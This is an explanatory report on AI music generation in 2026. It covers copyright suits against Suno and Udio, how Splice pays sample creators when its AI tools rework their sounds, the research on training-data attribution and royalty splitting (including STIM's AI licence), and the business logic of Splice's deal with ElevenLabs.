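Suno and Udio, two of ElevenLabs' competitors, got their first major-label licences only after the labels had sued them. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston in June 2024 and brought a parallel case against Udio, accusing both of mass copyright infringement. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025), and Warner settled the following month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Both labels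 agreed to support new Udio services based on licensed music. Warner now works with Suno too. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno will share revenue with its partners, who also include Believe. Five months earlier, Believe had blocked music made with Suno while licensing its own to ElevenLabs.

In September 2026, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was also suing Udio over 30,000 songs. The music publisher Round Hill had sued Suno in August, and the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians had just followed with a class action. A German court had already found that Suno infringed copyright. 404 Media's *Hack reveals Suno AI music generator scraped YouTube, Deezer and Genius* reports, based on data from a hacker, that Suno copied millions of songs and lyrics from those services. Suno also used Freesound, a library of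 recorded sounds. ElevenLabs, by contrast, had agreements with several music companies when it launched its first music model.

ElevenLabs has faced lawsuits of its own, but the two described in Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s* are about voices, not music. Two voice actors accused the company of cloning their voices, and it settled with them in November 2025. Journalists and voice workers filed a class action in Illinois in May 2026, alleging that ElevenLabs extracted voiceprints from their recordings without consent. That case was still pending in September. There may also be a copyright claim over music that the article doesn't mention, since it isn't based on a complete search of court records.

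### Outside checks on the training data

ElevenLabs does not cite an outside audit or certification of its training data in its launch posts for v2 and v2.5. The outside company that Kobalt described would check the model's output, not its training data. A model could learn from an unlicensed song without ever reproducing enough of it for a detection system to identify it.

A California law may offer another way to check what the models were trained on. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers of generative AI had to disclose information about their training data by 1 January 2026, including where it came from and what kind of content it contains. They must do so again for each later release. ElevenLabs released both v2 and v2.5 after that deadline.

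Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, made under the same law, reports that Suno trained on more than 100 million music files and also uses customers' activity and content to improve its models. A songwriter can't tell from that total whether Suno used a particular song. If ElevenLabs named its suppliers in a disclosure, musicians could at least learn whether v2.5 was trained on music from Merlin, Kobalt or Believe.

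## How does Splice pay creators when AI reworks their samples?

Splice pays sample creators for downloads. In April 2026, a month before the ElevenLabs partnership, Splice extended this system to sounds that AI makes from a creator's sample.

### Credits and payouts

A standard subscription includes a monthly allowance of credits. Splice charges one credit for any sample, from a single drum hit to a long loop, and up to three for presets and MIDI patterns (which contain notes but no sound). Unused credits roll over to the next month. In November 2026, the Creator plan cost $19.99 a month for about 200 downloads, and the Sounds plan cost $12.99 a month, billed yearly, for about 100, according to Splice's *Everything you need to finish your next release*. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays about 10 or 13 cents per credit, depending on the plan.

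Splice doesn't publish how much of what a customer pays reaches the creator. The clearest account of its payment method is a TechCrunch article reposted by Technology Today Nigeria (2019). At the time, Splice put its subscription revenue into a pool and divided it among artists according to their downloads. Martocci, the co-founder, confirmed that artists received most of the revenue from the sample marketplace. In a system like this, a download is worth the creators' share of the pool divided by the number of downloads, so its value can change from month to month. Splice may have changed both the share and the method since then.

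Sanchez reports in *Sample Pack Sales* that Splice, Loopmasters and ADSR publish no split, while their competitor Producer Loops publishes a 50% commission. A company that sells through credits can still publish a rate. Adobe sells stock images partly through credits, and in *Royalty rates for content* it promises contributors 33% of the net price for a photo and 35% for a video.

Some Splice plans for Ableton Live, Studio One and Pro Tools let subscribers license up to 100 new sounds a day inside those programs without a monthly credit allowance. Splice's guide to the plans doesn't explain how creators earn from those downloads.

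The published totals are also old. Splice's *You’ve paid $25 million to musicians* (February 2020) covered all payments since the sample library opened in 2015. Splice's *We want to help a million more people make music* (2020) reported that musicians had received more than $11 million that year by the end of October. In early 2023, Music Business Worldwide's *We’re in a renaissance for creativity* repeated an earlier figure of over $30 million. That figure was probably more than two years out of date, because the two 2020 totals already add up to more than $30 million, even allowing for some overlap.

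Srivastava gave a more recent but vaguer account in a March 2025 interview for The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, published as Patel's *Splice CEO Kakul Srivastava on where to draw hard lines around AI*. She said that some people earn hundreds of thousands of dollars from Splice, and that the revenue shared with artists "over time" was at an all-time high. If she meant the running total, which never falls, this had to be true. She did not say what a typical creator earns.

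Sample creators earn nothing extra when a song like "Espresso" becomes a hit. Srivastava described this to Patel as the downside of a royalty-free system, which spares producers from clearing the rights. Wavs, another sample service, explains in *Royalty vs Royalty Free* that some of its samples are royalty-free, but others need clearing if a major label distributes the track or the track passes 1 million streams, and the creator then earns royalties. On Splice, a sound earns more only if more people download it or if creators find another way to sell it. Variations gives subscribers a reason to pay for the same sound more than once.

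### The three tools

Variations came out on 3 April 2026 in a public test version of the Splice Sounds plugin. Splice announced it more widely on 15 April, together with Craft and Magic Fit.

To use Variations, a subscriber chooses a sample and licenses it with a credit. The plugin then makes five new versions, which by default match the key and tempo of the session in the DAW. According to Splice, the subscriber can choose a scale, give particular notes more weight and set how closely the results follow those weights. MusicRadar's *Splice launches generative AI tools that fairly compensate sample creators* also mentions a setting for complexity. Subscribers can listen to all five versions before they pay for any. One of Splice's screenshots shows five horn parts in D-sharp minor at 120 beats per minute, each 16 seconds long. At that tempo, 16 seconds is eight bars of 4/4, about the right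 length to loop.

A DAW can already stretch a loop or move it to another key. Splice says Variations can also change a sample's structure and fit it to a chord progression, which would often require new notes. The tool could also reduce the problem Asher Monroe and Justin Bieber ran into when their songs used the same sample pack, because two producers who each generated a variation of the same melody would be less likely to release the same notes.

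Craft is part of INSTRUMENT, Splice's plugin for playing software instruments. It analyses the frequencies in a loop and turns it into a sound that a producer can play from a keyboard. The producer can switch between the original sample and 12 versions with different tonal qualities. Splice advertises Craft on its website for one-shots, which are single sounds such as a drum hit or one sung note. But in its instructions for the tool, Splice says that only licensed samples other than one-shots appear in Craft.

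Magic Fit adapts a sound to the harmony and rhythm of a producer's session. Splice scheduled it for summer 2026, and MusicRadar reported in April that the company had given no further details.

### Why the creator stays identifiable

All three tools start with a sample from Splice's catalogue. If a subscriber makes variations of one of Oliver's drum loops, Splice knows which loop the subscriber chose and who supplied it. When the subscriber downloads a variation, Splice can count another credit for Oliver without analysing the audio, even if the new drum part sounds nothing like the old one.

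Splice also doesn't need to track what the producer does with the sound, because it counts the credit at the download. Payment doesn't depend on whether the producer uses the variation in a hit, changes it beyond recognition or never opens the file.

This system depends on accurate records. If someone sold Splice a recording that belonged to another musician, the wrong person would earn from the sample and from every variation of it. Srivastava told Patel that Splice staff check where sounds came from before accepting them. It is also unclear who counts as the creator when a sample label supplied the recording. Presumably Splice pays the label, and the musician who played the part depends on a separate contract with that label.

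The result depends on the recordings used to train the model as well as the chosen sample. Suppose a horn loop contains four notes and a variation of it contains seven, arranged over different chords. The model generated the extra notes using what it had learned from other recordings in training. Splice can trace the variation to the supplier of the horn loop, but that doesn't identify the musicians who contributed to the training.

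### Three credits or two?

Splice has described the payments in slightly different ways. According to Music Business Worldwide and MusicRow, creators earn each time a subscriber uses their sound as a source, and again each time a subscriber downloads a variation. In *Make it till you make it*, Splice promises the creator "another credit when a variation is used", but in an almost identical sentence in *The future of Music Creation Is here*, it promises only "a credit".

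Suppose a subscriber licenses a guitar loop, generates five variations and downloads two. Under the April launch wording, the guitarist earns three credits, one for the source and two for the variations. The word "another" in that wording suggests three because it implies that the guitarist has already received one. Someone who read only the promise of "a credit" per variation might expect two in total.

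Splice said in a post on 3 April that subscribers must first spend a credit on the source sample, then one more on each variation they download, "compensating the original creator again". Downloading two variations of a loop would therefore take three credits, or two if the subscriber had already licensed the loop. MusicRadar also reported that Splice would pay creators "equally" for the use of variations, which suggests that a variation counts for as much as an ordinary download.

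| What the subscriber does | New credits for the creator |
|---|---|
| Licenses a loop, generates five variations and downloads none | 1 |
| Licenses a loop and downloads two variations | 3 |
| Licenses a loop and downloads all five variations | 6 |
| Downloads two variations of a loop licensed earlier | 2 |

Splice promises to pay creators each time a sound is "used as a source," which seems to mean the ordinary payment for a download. It could also mean a payment for every batch of variations, including those the subscriber rejects, but Splice's instructions mention a charge only for licensing the sample and for licensing each variation. In April, Splice added the payment for each variation.

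Splice hasn't published a rate, so these totals can't be converted into dollars. Splice says in its FAQ that each variation licensed with a credit "contributes toward" the creator's payment. That would fit the pooled system from 2019, in which credits are a way of counting downloads, not a fixed sum.

A pool would also mean that creators don't always earn more when subscribers spend more credits. Wieduwilt (2026), in *Splice launches 3 GenAI tools (Variations, Craft, Magic Fit)*, warned that the payment per download could fall if variations added downloads without enlarging the pool. As a hypothetical example, if Splice had $500 to share among 10,000 downloads, each would be worth 5 cents. If subscribers then spent 2,000 leftover credits on variations, each download would be worth about 4.2 cents. A creator with 100 ordinary downloads would earn $4.17 instead of $5, and would need 20 downloads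 of variations to make up the difference.

Subscribers might instead use credits they would have spent on other samples. The number of downloads would then stay the same, but money would move from the creators of those samples to the creator whose sound the subscriber kept reworking. Creators as a group would gain only if Variations increased the pool, for example because subscribers stayed longer or moved to a more expensive plan. Splice gives no figures on this in its launch post or help pages.

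### Payment for Craft and Magic Fit

A subscriber has to license a loop before using it in Craft, so the loop's creator should earn at least the usual credit. Splice's instructions for Craft don't mention a second credit for turning the loop into an instrument, and subscribers with the required Creator or Creator+ plan can apparently do this at no further cost. The loop's creator may therefore earn one credit for a sample that the subscriber later plays in dozens of songs.

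This seems to conflict with Splice's promise on its main website that it won't generate from anyone's work "without paying them again". Craft uses AI to make 12 altered versions of a sample, which seems to count as generating from someone's work. Splice could pay creators out of subscription revenue without charging the user a credit, but it doesn't mention doing so in the instructions.

The payment terms for Magic Fit are even less clear, because the launch coverage didn't include any. Splice promises generally that creators "get compensated when their work powers something new". The credit for the original sample might satisfy that promise, or Splice might owe the creator a second payment each time the tool adapts the sound.

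### Payment for training

Splice says it trained Variations on "licensed, royalty-free content" and not on subscribers' projects or personal data. Its own library fits that description, but so do many others, and Splice does not say which it used. Srivastava told Music Business Worldwide in 2023 that Splice's AI for finding similar and complementary sounds was "constantly trained" on the company's own library. That AI searches existing recordings and doesn't generate new ones.

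In its *Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Splice commits to training only on sounds it has the right to use and says people get paid when their sounds "contribute to AI-powered features". A recording could contribute by helping to train a model or by serving as the source of a variation, but Splice describes a payment method only for the source. A percussionist whose recordings helped to train the model, but whose loops nobody chose, would earn nothing from these credits. Kobalt's deal with ElevenLabs, by contrast, pays for works in the training set. Splice may pay for training under private contracts, but it doesn't mention a separate fee in its principles or its account of Variations.

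Splice also says on its website, "We will never train AI on your work." "Your work" more likely means the music that subscribers make than the recordings in the library, because Splice says much the same about subscribers' projects elsewhere and had already trained its search technology on creators' sounds. A sample creator could easily take the sentence as a promise about those recordings.

### Consent and opting out

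Splice's contracts with its sample creators are the most important agreements here, but Splice does not appear to publish them. Some creators have supplied sounds since 2015, long before anyone could generate a convincing guitar part from a sample. Their contracts may mention AI explicitly, or they may give Splice a general right to adapt recordings that is broad enough to cover AI.

Splice's *Terms of Use* (2014), in the version dated 29 September 2025, prohibit subscribers from using Splice's sounds as source or training material for AI models. A producer who uploaded a Splice loop to ElevenLabs' app as a reference clip would probably break this rule, even though Variations also makes new audio from a loop. The rule protects creators' income because Splice can count a credit for a variation made in its own plugin but not for one made elsewhere. It also gives Splice control over who can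 offer such tools.

Wieduwilt, who runs the site AI Musicpreneur, pointed out that Splice's launch materials didn't address whether creators had agreed to this use of their work. He thought the terms they had accepted probably allowed it, and noted that Splice had announced no way to opt out. Splice's FAQ explains how creators earn from Variations but doesn't mention an opt-out either. The company also advertises the tool for any sample in its catalogue, which suggests it has excluded few creators, if any.

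According to its AI principles, Splice consults musicians through an early-access group called Soundcheck, whose members test features and report problems. But these testers can't give permission on behalf of everyone whose samples are in the library. Kobalt went further by asking each songwriter to opt in before ElevenLabs could use a song.

An opt-out from Variations should be fairly easy to build. Every variation starts with a known sample, so Splice could switch the feature off for a creator's sounds and keep selling the originals. Removing a creator's influence from a model after training would be much harder, which is one reason to ask about training beforehand.

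### What sample creators have said

Both sample creators quoted at the launch supported it. Ms Mavy, who founded the sample label Afroplug, said that payment for each download was "exactly what the industry needs as AI tools scale". She expected the tools to create more uses for her label's sounds and more ways to earn. Oliver said that artists often feel like an afterthought when companies rush out AI tools, and that Splice had taken the opposite approach by building with creators.

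Splice chose both of them for its press release, so their comments are weak evidence of what its other suppliers think. They also spoke on launch day, before creators could have earned much from Variations. Ms Mavy's comment is more informative because she addressed the payment model directly, but she spoke as the owner of a label. A session musician whose label keeps most of the payment might see the model differently.

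Splice's website has two more testimonials from sample creators. One opens in almost the same words as Oliver's quotation but ends differently, so Splice may have edited one or both quotations. The other testimonial praises the technology but doesn't mention pay.

Music Business Worldwide, MusicRow and MusicRadar included no comments from sample creators beyond those in the release. Wieduwilt, who writes about AI music, was more critical, but he was not speaking as a Splice supplier. He advised creators to check their payment per download before variations became common, so they could compare it with later statements.

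## Can payment be traced when a model generates a sound from scratch?

Splice can pay for a variation because the subscriber chose its source, but someone who types "dusty reggaeton drums, 98 BPM" hasn't chosen a sample. The model draws on its whole training set, which may contain 100,000 recordings or more. Splice can't pay a full credit to everyone whose recordings are in it, so paying them would require a way to divide the money.

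Training-data attribution estimates how much each training recording contributed to an output. The ideal test is to retrain the model without one recording and see how much less likely it becomes to generate the same sound. Retraining a large model for every recording would take far too much computation, so researchers use substitutes that require less.

### Comparing sounds

The simplest substitute is to search for training recordings that resemble the output. An encoder, a network trained to describe audio, turns the output and each training recording into lists of numbers called embeddings. Software then compares the output's list with each recording's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The software then ranks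 the recordings by score. This doesn't require access to the music model, so Splice could do it for its own library without ElevenLabs' help.

But similarity isn't proof of influence. Two producers can program almost the same reggaeton beat without hearing each other's work, so a loop may resemble an output even if the model never trained on it. A recording can also influence an output that sounds quite different, for example by teaching the model how a snare drum fades in a large room. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier music experiments in which similarity matched influence poorly on average, although the two agreed on the most influential recordings. Some of the similar recordings had made the output less likely.

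The ranking also depends on the encoder. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) compared three encoders on the same collection of music. The main pattern in one encoder's rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with timbre, the character of a sound, compared with 0.45 for an encoder designed to recognise cover versions. A guitarist with a distinctive tone could earn more under the first encoder than the second, even with the same music model.

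In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested similarity methods on outputs whose sources they knew. They fine-tuned copies of three text-to-music models on one to six clips of a particular melody, instrument, musician or genre. The resulting 648 models generated 95,456 samples. Four encoders struggled to reliably identify the clips behind each sample, even with an extra layer trained for the task. This is discouraging because each model was fine-tuned on only a handful of clips, while a commercial model learns from a huge collection. Some of the errors may come from the test itself, though, since a model can train on a clip and still generate a sample that the clip barely influenced.

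### Estimating influence

Researchers can also examine the music model itself. Training on a recording adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its error on that recording. Researchers calculate which adjustment would make the generated output more likely and compare it with the adjustment from the recording. If the two adjustments go in similar directions, training on the recording probably helped produce the output.

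Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, and raising both equally, a direction of (1, 1), would make the output more likely. A recording that pushes them by (2, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. One that pushes them by (−1, 0) scores −1, so training on it made the output slightly less likely. Real models have hundreds of millions of these numbers or more, so most methods compress the directions before comparing them.

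Han and colleagues tested six such methods and three variants in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. They fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks, then generated 480 outputs in 12 genres with each model. Some segments scored highly for almost every output. This pattern, shared across outputs, accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and method, compared with 0.2% by chance.

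The researchers then removed the 3,000 segments with the highest common scores and fine-tuned the original models again. This made the 480 outputs less likely than removing 3,000 random segments did. So these recordings seem to help the models with music in general, and it may be fair to pay their creators a little for every output. But a company should make that choice deliberately, because using the raw scores would send part of every payment to the same people whether the customer asked for folk or techno.

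In *ARIA*, Han and colleagues tested four methods on a model that generates audio in three stages. At the middle stage, two of the methods gave almost the same scores regardless of the music they were explaining, with an average correlation of 0.99 across 7,148 cases. The average correlation for the other two was about 0.05. Royalties based on either of the first two methods would keep going to the same musicians, even if the monthly figures looked precise.

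### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it forgets a particular recording. If forgetting a guitar loop makes the model much worse at predicting a generated guitar part, the loop probably contributed to it. Testing every training recording this way would take too long, so researchers at Sony AI reversed the process. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, used these steps:

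1. Measure the model's error on each training recording.
2. Make a copy of the model forget the generated track, while limiting changes that would damage what it knows about other music.
3. Measure the copy's error on each training recording.
4. Subtract the first error from the second. A recording whose error rises from 0.40 to 0.46 scores 0.06.

Researchers trained a text-to-music diffusion model on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music. To check their tracing method, they made the model forget each of 40 training tracks in turn and measured which track's error rose most. With the best settings, the forgotten track had an average rank of 1.0, a perfect result. With one poor choice of settings, its average rank was about 6,616, because the model was also forgetting the long silences that padded out short files.

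This test shows that the method can identify a track the model has just forgotten, but tracing a new piece of music is harder because it may have thousands of small influences. The Sony team also generated 16 two-minute tracks. Nobody knew which recordings had influenced them, so the team could only compare its scores with those from four other methods. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.56, so a musician's pay could depend heavily on the choice of method.

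Another Sony AI study, *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), raises more doubts. It tested attribution methods on image models small enough to retrain. The researchers removed the images that each method ranked as most influential, retrained the model and checked whether its pictures changed more than they did after random removals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the unlearning method that Choi's team had adapted for music scored only 0.51 to 0.55. An improved version scored 0.76 to 0.90, but the researchers didn't test it on music.

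Cost is another obstacle. The music experiment needed about five hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips to remeasure the errors for each generated track. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) estimated the cost at about $250 per track. That is around 2,000 times what a Splice subscriber pays for a credit. A company could instead test a small sample of outputs and use the results to divide all the money.

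### Ways to divide the money

A company can still pay musicians without measuring their influence. The simplest way is a flat licence fee. Musicians know in advance what they will get, but they earn nothing extra if the tool becomes popular. An equal share of a revenue pool grows with the business, but a recording that shaped thousands of outputs earns the same as one that barely affected any.

A company can also divide the pool by something it can count. Kobalt's deal with ElevenLabs starts with the number of works used in training. Aimi's *Why Independent Artists Need a Fair Generative-AI Royalty Model* describes a service that builds music from artists' own recordings and divides its pool by how many milliseconds each one plays. Aimi can measure this because its software uses known recordings. A model that generates new audio has no equivalent playing time.

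If attribution scores determine payment, creator i receives P × a_i / Σa, where P is the payment pool, a_i is that creator's score and Σa is the sum of all creators' scores. Suppose three creators share a $1,000 pool and have 10, 30 and 60 recordings in the training set. Their correct attribution scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

| How the company divides $1,000 | Creator A | Creator B | Creator C |
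|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $333.33 | $333.33 | $333.33 |
| Number of training recordings | $100.00 | $300.00 | $600.00 |
| Correct scores | $500.00 | $300.00 | $200.00 |
| C's score is 0.1 too high | $454.55 | $272.73 | $272.73 |
| C's score is 0.1 too low | $555.56 | $333.33 | $111.11 |

An error in C's score changes everyone's pay because all three share the same pool. C earns 36% too much if the score is 0.1 too high, and 44% too little if it is 0.1 too low. The same overestimate for A would raise A's pay by only 9%. The same error therefore distorts pay most for people with small contributions, and almost every contribution is small in a training set of 100,000 recordings.

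Negative scores need a separate rule. If C scored −0.2, A would receive $833.33, B would receive $500, and C would owe $333.33 under the formula. A company could treat negative scores as zero, but that would distort the other payments.

### STIM's AI licence

STIM, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 Swedish songwriters, composers and publishers, uses a mixture of these rules. It launched its AI licence in 2025 and charges AI companies both for training and for the music their models generate. STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence. It plans to divide the money from generated music by attribution score. Where the scores aren't reliable enough, it will instead look at how the AI company used the works in training.

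STIM is cautious about attribution, which it calls "relatively new and untested". At first, it requires AI companies to submit monthly analyses so it can learn how well the technology works. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, companies must use an attribution provider that the licensor has approved, and they need a new licence if they retrain the model. The first version of the licence covers only music whose songwriters and publishers agreed to take part after STIM asked them individually.

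The first customer for STIM's AI music licence was Songfox, a Stockholm startup that lets people make covers and AI-generated songs. A company called Sureel handles attribution. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* says that Sureel can trace each output to the works that influenced it and that creators can audit the revenue in real time. STIM describes the technology much less confidently. It gives no royalty rates or payout totals in its public explanations, so it is unclear what a songwriter earns.

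The launch announcement also described the attribution technology as neutral and independent. But Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reported that Warner Music agreed to buy Sureel in June 2026. If AI services used Sureel's scores to divide money between Warner and its competitors, those competitors would have good reason to ask for an outside check.

The German society GEMA proposes a similar split between training and output. Its *Two components* argues that fair payment should reflect both the training and what the AI-generated music earns in the market.

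### Are imperfect scores good enough?

The law firm Venable argues that payment could be traced when a model generates a sound from scratch. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) points out that the music business already divides money using samples, proxies and negotiated rules. On this view, attribution needs to be reliable enough for people to trust the payments, but not certain.

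The $1,000 example gives this argument some support. Equal shares would send $166.67 to the wrong people, while paying by score would misdirect only $72.73 if C's score were 0.1 too high. Equal shares would do better only if the overestimate exceeded about 0.26, which is more than C's whole correct score. Random errors also shrink when a company averages many results. If each output's score for C had an independent random error of about 0.1, the typical error in the average of 100 outputs would be about 0.01, and C's pay would be off by roughly $8.

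However, the best direct test suggests that today's scores are much worse than those in the example. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, fine-tuned Stable Audio Open on music by 22 artists. They repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They compared the models on 200 generated outputs to measure each artist's real contribution, then checked the estimates from two attribution methods against those measurements.

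They also worked out when a royalty based on these scores would be better than a fixed fee. A royalty ties pay to contribution, but errors in the scores make an artist's income rise and fall for no good reason. If S is the strength of the real signal divided by the strength of the noise, and r is how strongly the artist dislikes uncertain income, their formula for the best royalty rate is

S / (1 + S) ÷ r

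The typical artist had an S of about 0.05. With r set at 2, the best royalty rate is about 2.4% of the revenue that the scores attribute to the artist, so a fixed fee would provide most of the pay. If S rose to 1, the rate would be 25%. At most one of the 22 artists had scores accurate enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that writes notes instead of audio, no artist had scores that accurate.

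Averaging over more outputs wouldn't fix all of the errors, because for six artists under one method and three under the other, the score tended to fall when the real contribution rose. The two methods also ranked the artists in a similar order, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand. A shared pool would cancel out a difference that applied equally to everyone, but a contract that paid a set amount per point would not.

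For now, the stronger case is for paying fixed fees or simple shares while collecting attribution scores until the scores prove accurate. STIM's fallback rule allows this. Companies may be slow to adopt attribution-based payments on their own. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company that cares only about profit always prefers a fixed fee, because otherwise it has to compensate artists for the risk of an unpredictable royalty.

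### What could work for Splice

Published accounts of the Splice partnership don't report that either company has adopted attribution scores or a training pool for the joint tools. The options for tracing payment depend largely on what a subscriber puts into the tool.

If the subscriber starts with a Splice loop, the company can record which loop and pay by the credit, as it does for Variations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of record in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*. Most of them work for Neutune, which developed the system they tested. Their model takes one recording as a guide to tone and can take another as a guide to harmony. When they replaced the tone guide, the new part's similarity in tone to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, about the usual similarity between a part and its own guide.

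In the same test, the output of a competing model, ACE-Step, reflected the tone of the guide recording but little of the harmony of the other recording. Assigning credit from a record of inputs alone would have overstated the second recording's effect. Splice could run similar tests on ElevenLabs' models to see whether the loop it pays for shapes the result.

Splice could also trace a sound to a known source when the subscriber types a description. The tool would first search the library for a matching sample, and the model would then rework it. The creator of that sample would earn a credit, but the subscriber might get something less original than a sound made from text alone.

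Splice could also fine-tune a model on one sample from each of 50 creators and split each payment equally, at 2% each. It might be practical to measure each file's effect by repeating the fine-tuning without it, since 50 rounds would take roughly four to eight hours at the speed ElevenLabs advertises. The result would cover only the 50 added files, not the music ElevenLabs used to train the original model.

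Payments are hardest to trace back to that original training set. Influence estimates and unlearning require access to the model's internals, so ElevenLabs would have to run them or let someone else do so. Splice could compare outputs with its own library, but if ElevenLabs never trained on those sounds, the payment would go to Splice's creators for resemblance and not to the musicians whose work trained the model. An equal split like STIM's would be easier to run because it needs only a list of the works used in training and the people to pay. ElevenLabs should have most of that information from its licences, but Splice may not.

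## What does each company gain, and where do they compete?

A Splice tool that runs on ElevenLabs' models depends on ElevenLabs for its sound quality and for any record of the training data. Splice already had substantial technology of its own. It had worked on sound-matching software since 2019, and in the 13 months before the deal it bought an instrument maker and a voice AI company.

### What Splice already had

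Splice's first AI feature for users, Similar Sounds, came out in 2019. Splice (2022) explains that the feature compares the audio and ignores tags such as genre and key. A producer who finds a snare that is almost right can search the whole catalogue for similar ones.

Compatible Sounds, which followed in 2022, looks for sounds that go well together. A producer starts with one loop, and the software suggests others to build a "Stack" of up to eight layers. It matches each suggestion to the whole Stack, so a new bass line can change which guitar parts come up next. Splice said in June 2023 that users could export a Stack to Ableton Live with the pitch and tempo changes intact. In March 2025, Splice added a phone feature that finds sounds to match the harmony of a recorded vocal.

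These tools suited Splice's payment system because every result was a recording with a known creator. Splice told Music Business Worldwide that about 40% of its users had taken up its AI tools by April 2025. But a search can only find sounds that someone has already recorded.

Spitfire Audio, which Splice bought that month for a reported $50 million, supplied playable instruments. A sampled instrument stores recordings of individual notes, so a composer can write a new melody and hear it in the sound of the BBC Symphony Orchestra, for example. Spitfire had also recorded with the film composer Hans Zimmer and at Abbey Road Studios. Srivastava said in Splice's announcement of the purchase that customers wanted Splice's sounds "deeper in their workflows". The purchase led to INSTRUMENT, a plugin that Splice launched later in 2025 with more than 1,200 playable presets and that now contains Craft.

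Splice bought Kits AI in January 2026, gaining its generative voice models. One clones a singer's voice from a recording without separate training for each singer, and another generates vocals. Srivastava said that Kits had trained both on fully licensed data. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that checks whether AI companies had permission to use their training data, has also certified Kits' vocal technology. Kits claimed more than 7 million users and 80 million minutes of processed vocals, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice acquires AI-powered voice production platform Kits AI*. That averages about 11 minutes per user, so many probably tried it only once or twice.

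### Why use an outside model?

By May 2026, Splice's users could find a loop, rework it with Variations, play it as an instrument and generate a voice. A general music model can also generate drums, a string section or a complete song with vocals from a written description, and extend a recording or replace part of it. Splice would have needed a much larger training project to match that range by itself.

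Money is one likely reason Splice didn't try to build its own music model. Its annual revenue was more than $100 million in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*' sources, while ElevenLabs raised $500 million in a single funding round in February 2026. ElevenLabs also released three music models in 13 months. Renting a model lets a company move to the next version instead of continually paying to catch up with its own.

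Srivastava has also played down the importance of owning the model. At the HumanX conference in 2026, she called models "fantastic" but said that what ultimately mattered was the creator tool and how it helped users tell their story. She also said the right AI tools for musicians were not yet on the market, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Michael Nash takes aim at ‘false narrative of artist replacement’*. On that view, Splice can rent the model and compete on the tool. But ElevenLabs also rents its models to other companies, so Splice's advantage has to come from its catalogue, its interface and its place in producers' projects.

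Licensing may have mattered more than sound quality when Splice chose ElevenLabs, whose v2 model ranks tenth in Artificial Analysis' instrumental listening test. Suno scored higher, but Universal, which was already Splice's partner, was suing Suno.

Splice would also have less freedom in choosing suppliers. ElevenLabs' standard terms require written permission to offer one of its music models alongside models from other companies. Splice may have negotiated an exception, but without one it could not let subscribers choose between ElevenLabs and a competitor and would find it harder to switch suppliers gradually.

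### The agreement with Universal

Splice and Universal announced their partnership in December 2025 as a "joint exploration" of AI tools for musicians. They said they were planning commercial products, including AI-powered virtual instruments and tools that would let Universal's artists bring their own sounds into Splice's AI. Universal expected its artists to play a crucial role in guiding how the instruments were developed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Splice team up to collaborate on ‘next generation’ AI music*.

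An artist who brought in drum recordings might get an instrument that only they could use, or one that other subscribers could pay to play. The companies didn't say which they had in mind or how they would divide any revenue. MusicRadar's *Splice partners with UMG on the development of AI-powered tools* quotes an assurance that the technology would be used to make better tools and would not "generate" a library of samples.

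The agreement has few visible results so far. Srivastava and Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, discussed it at HumanX, but neither Music Business Worldwide's account of their conversation nor its report on the ElevenLabs deal in May names a joint product. Nash spoke mainly about strategy, arguing that listeners had no use for an explosion of AI-made songs and that AI would be more valuable as a "force multiplier" for artists.

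That argument suits Splice, which sells to people who make music. But Splice is no longer the only company working with ElevenLabs on tools for them, because Universal's September agreement also covers AI products for artists and songwriters.

### What ElevenLabs gains

ElevenLabs gains access to people who already pay for sounds. Splice had about 600,000 paying subscribers in April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*' sources. Its revenue of $100 million a year works out to about $14 a month per subscriber, though some of that money came from other products, such as rent-to-own plugins.

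Direct income from Splice is likely to be small for ElevenLabs. If Splice spent a tenth of that $100 million on generating audio, the $10 million would be about 1.4% of the $700 million in annual recurring revenue that Bloomberg's source attributed to ElevenLabs in November.

ElevenLabs may gain more from a place in the software producers already use. Someone who makes a loop in the ElevenMusic app has to download it, import it into a DAW and check that it fits. Splice already has plugins that let producers hear a loop in the context of the session, and its catalogue is available inside Ableton Live. A producer could use ElevenLabs' model there without opening an ElevenLabs product. Staniszewski described the benefit similarly when he spoke of embedding the models in Splice's workflow.

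ElevenLabs' partnership with FL Studio, the DAW made by Image-Line, also began with a plan to explore tools for producers, but the first step was a promotion. Subscribers to FL Cloud Pro, a paid service for FL Studio users, got three free months of ElevenLabs' Creator plan. ElevenLabs said that more than 10 million new people choose FL Studio each year and that more than 100 million producers had used it over 20 years.

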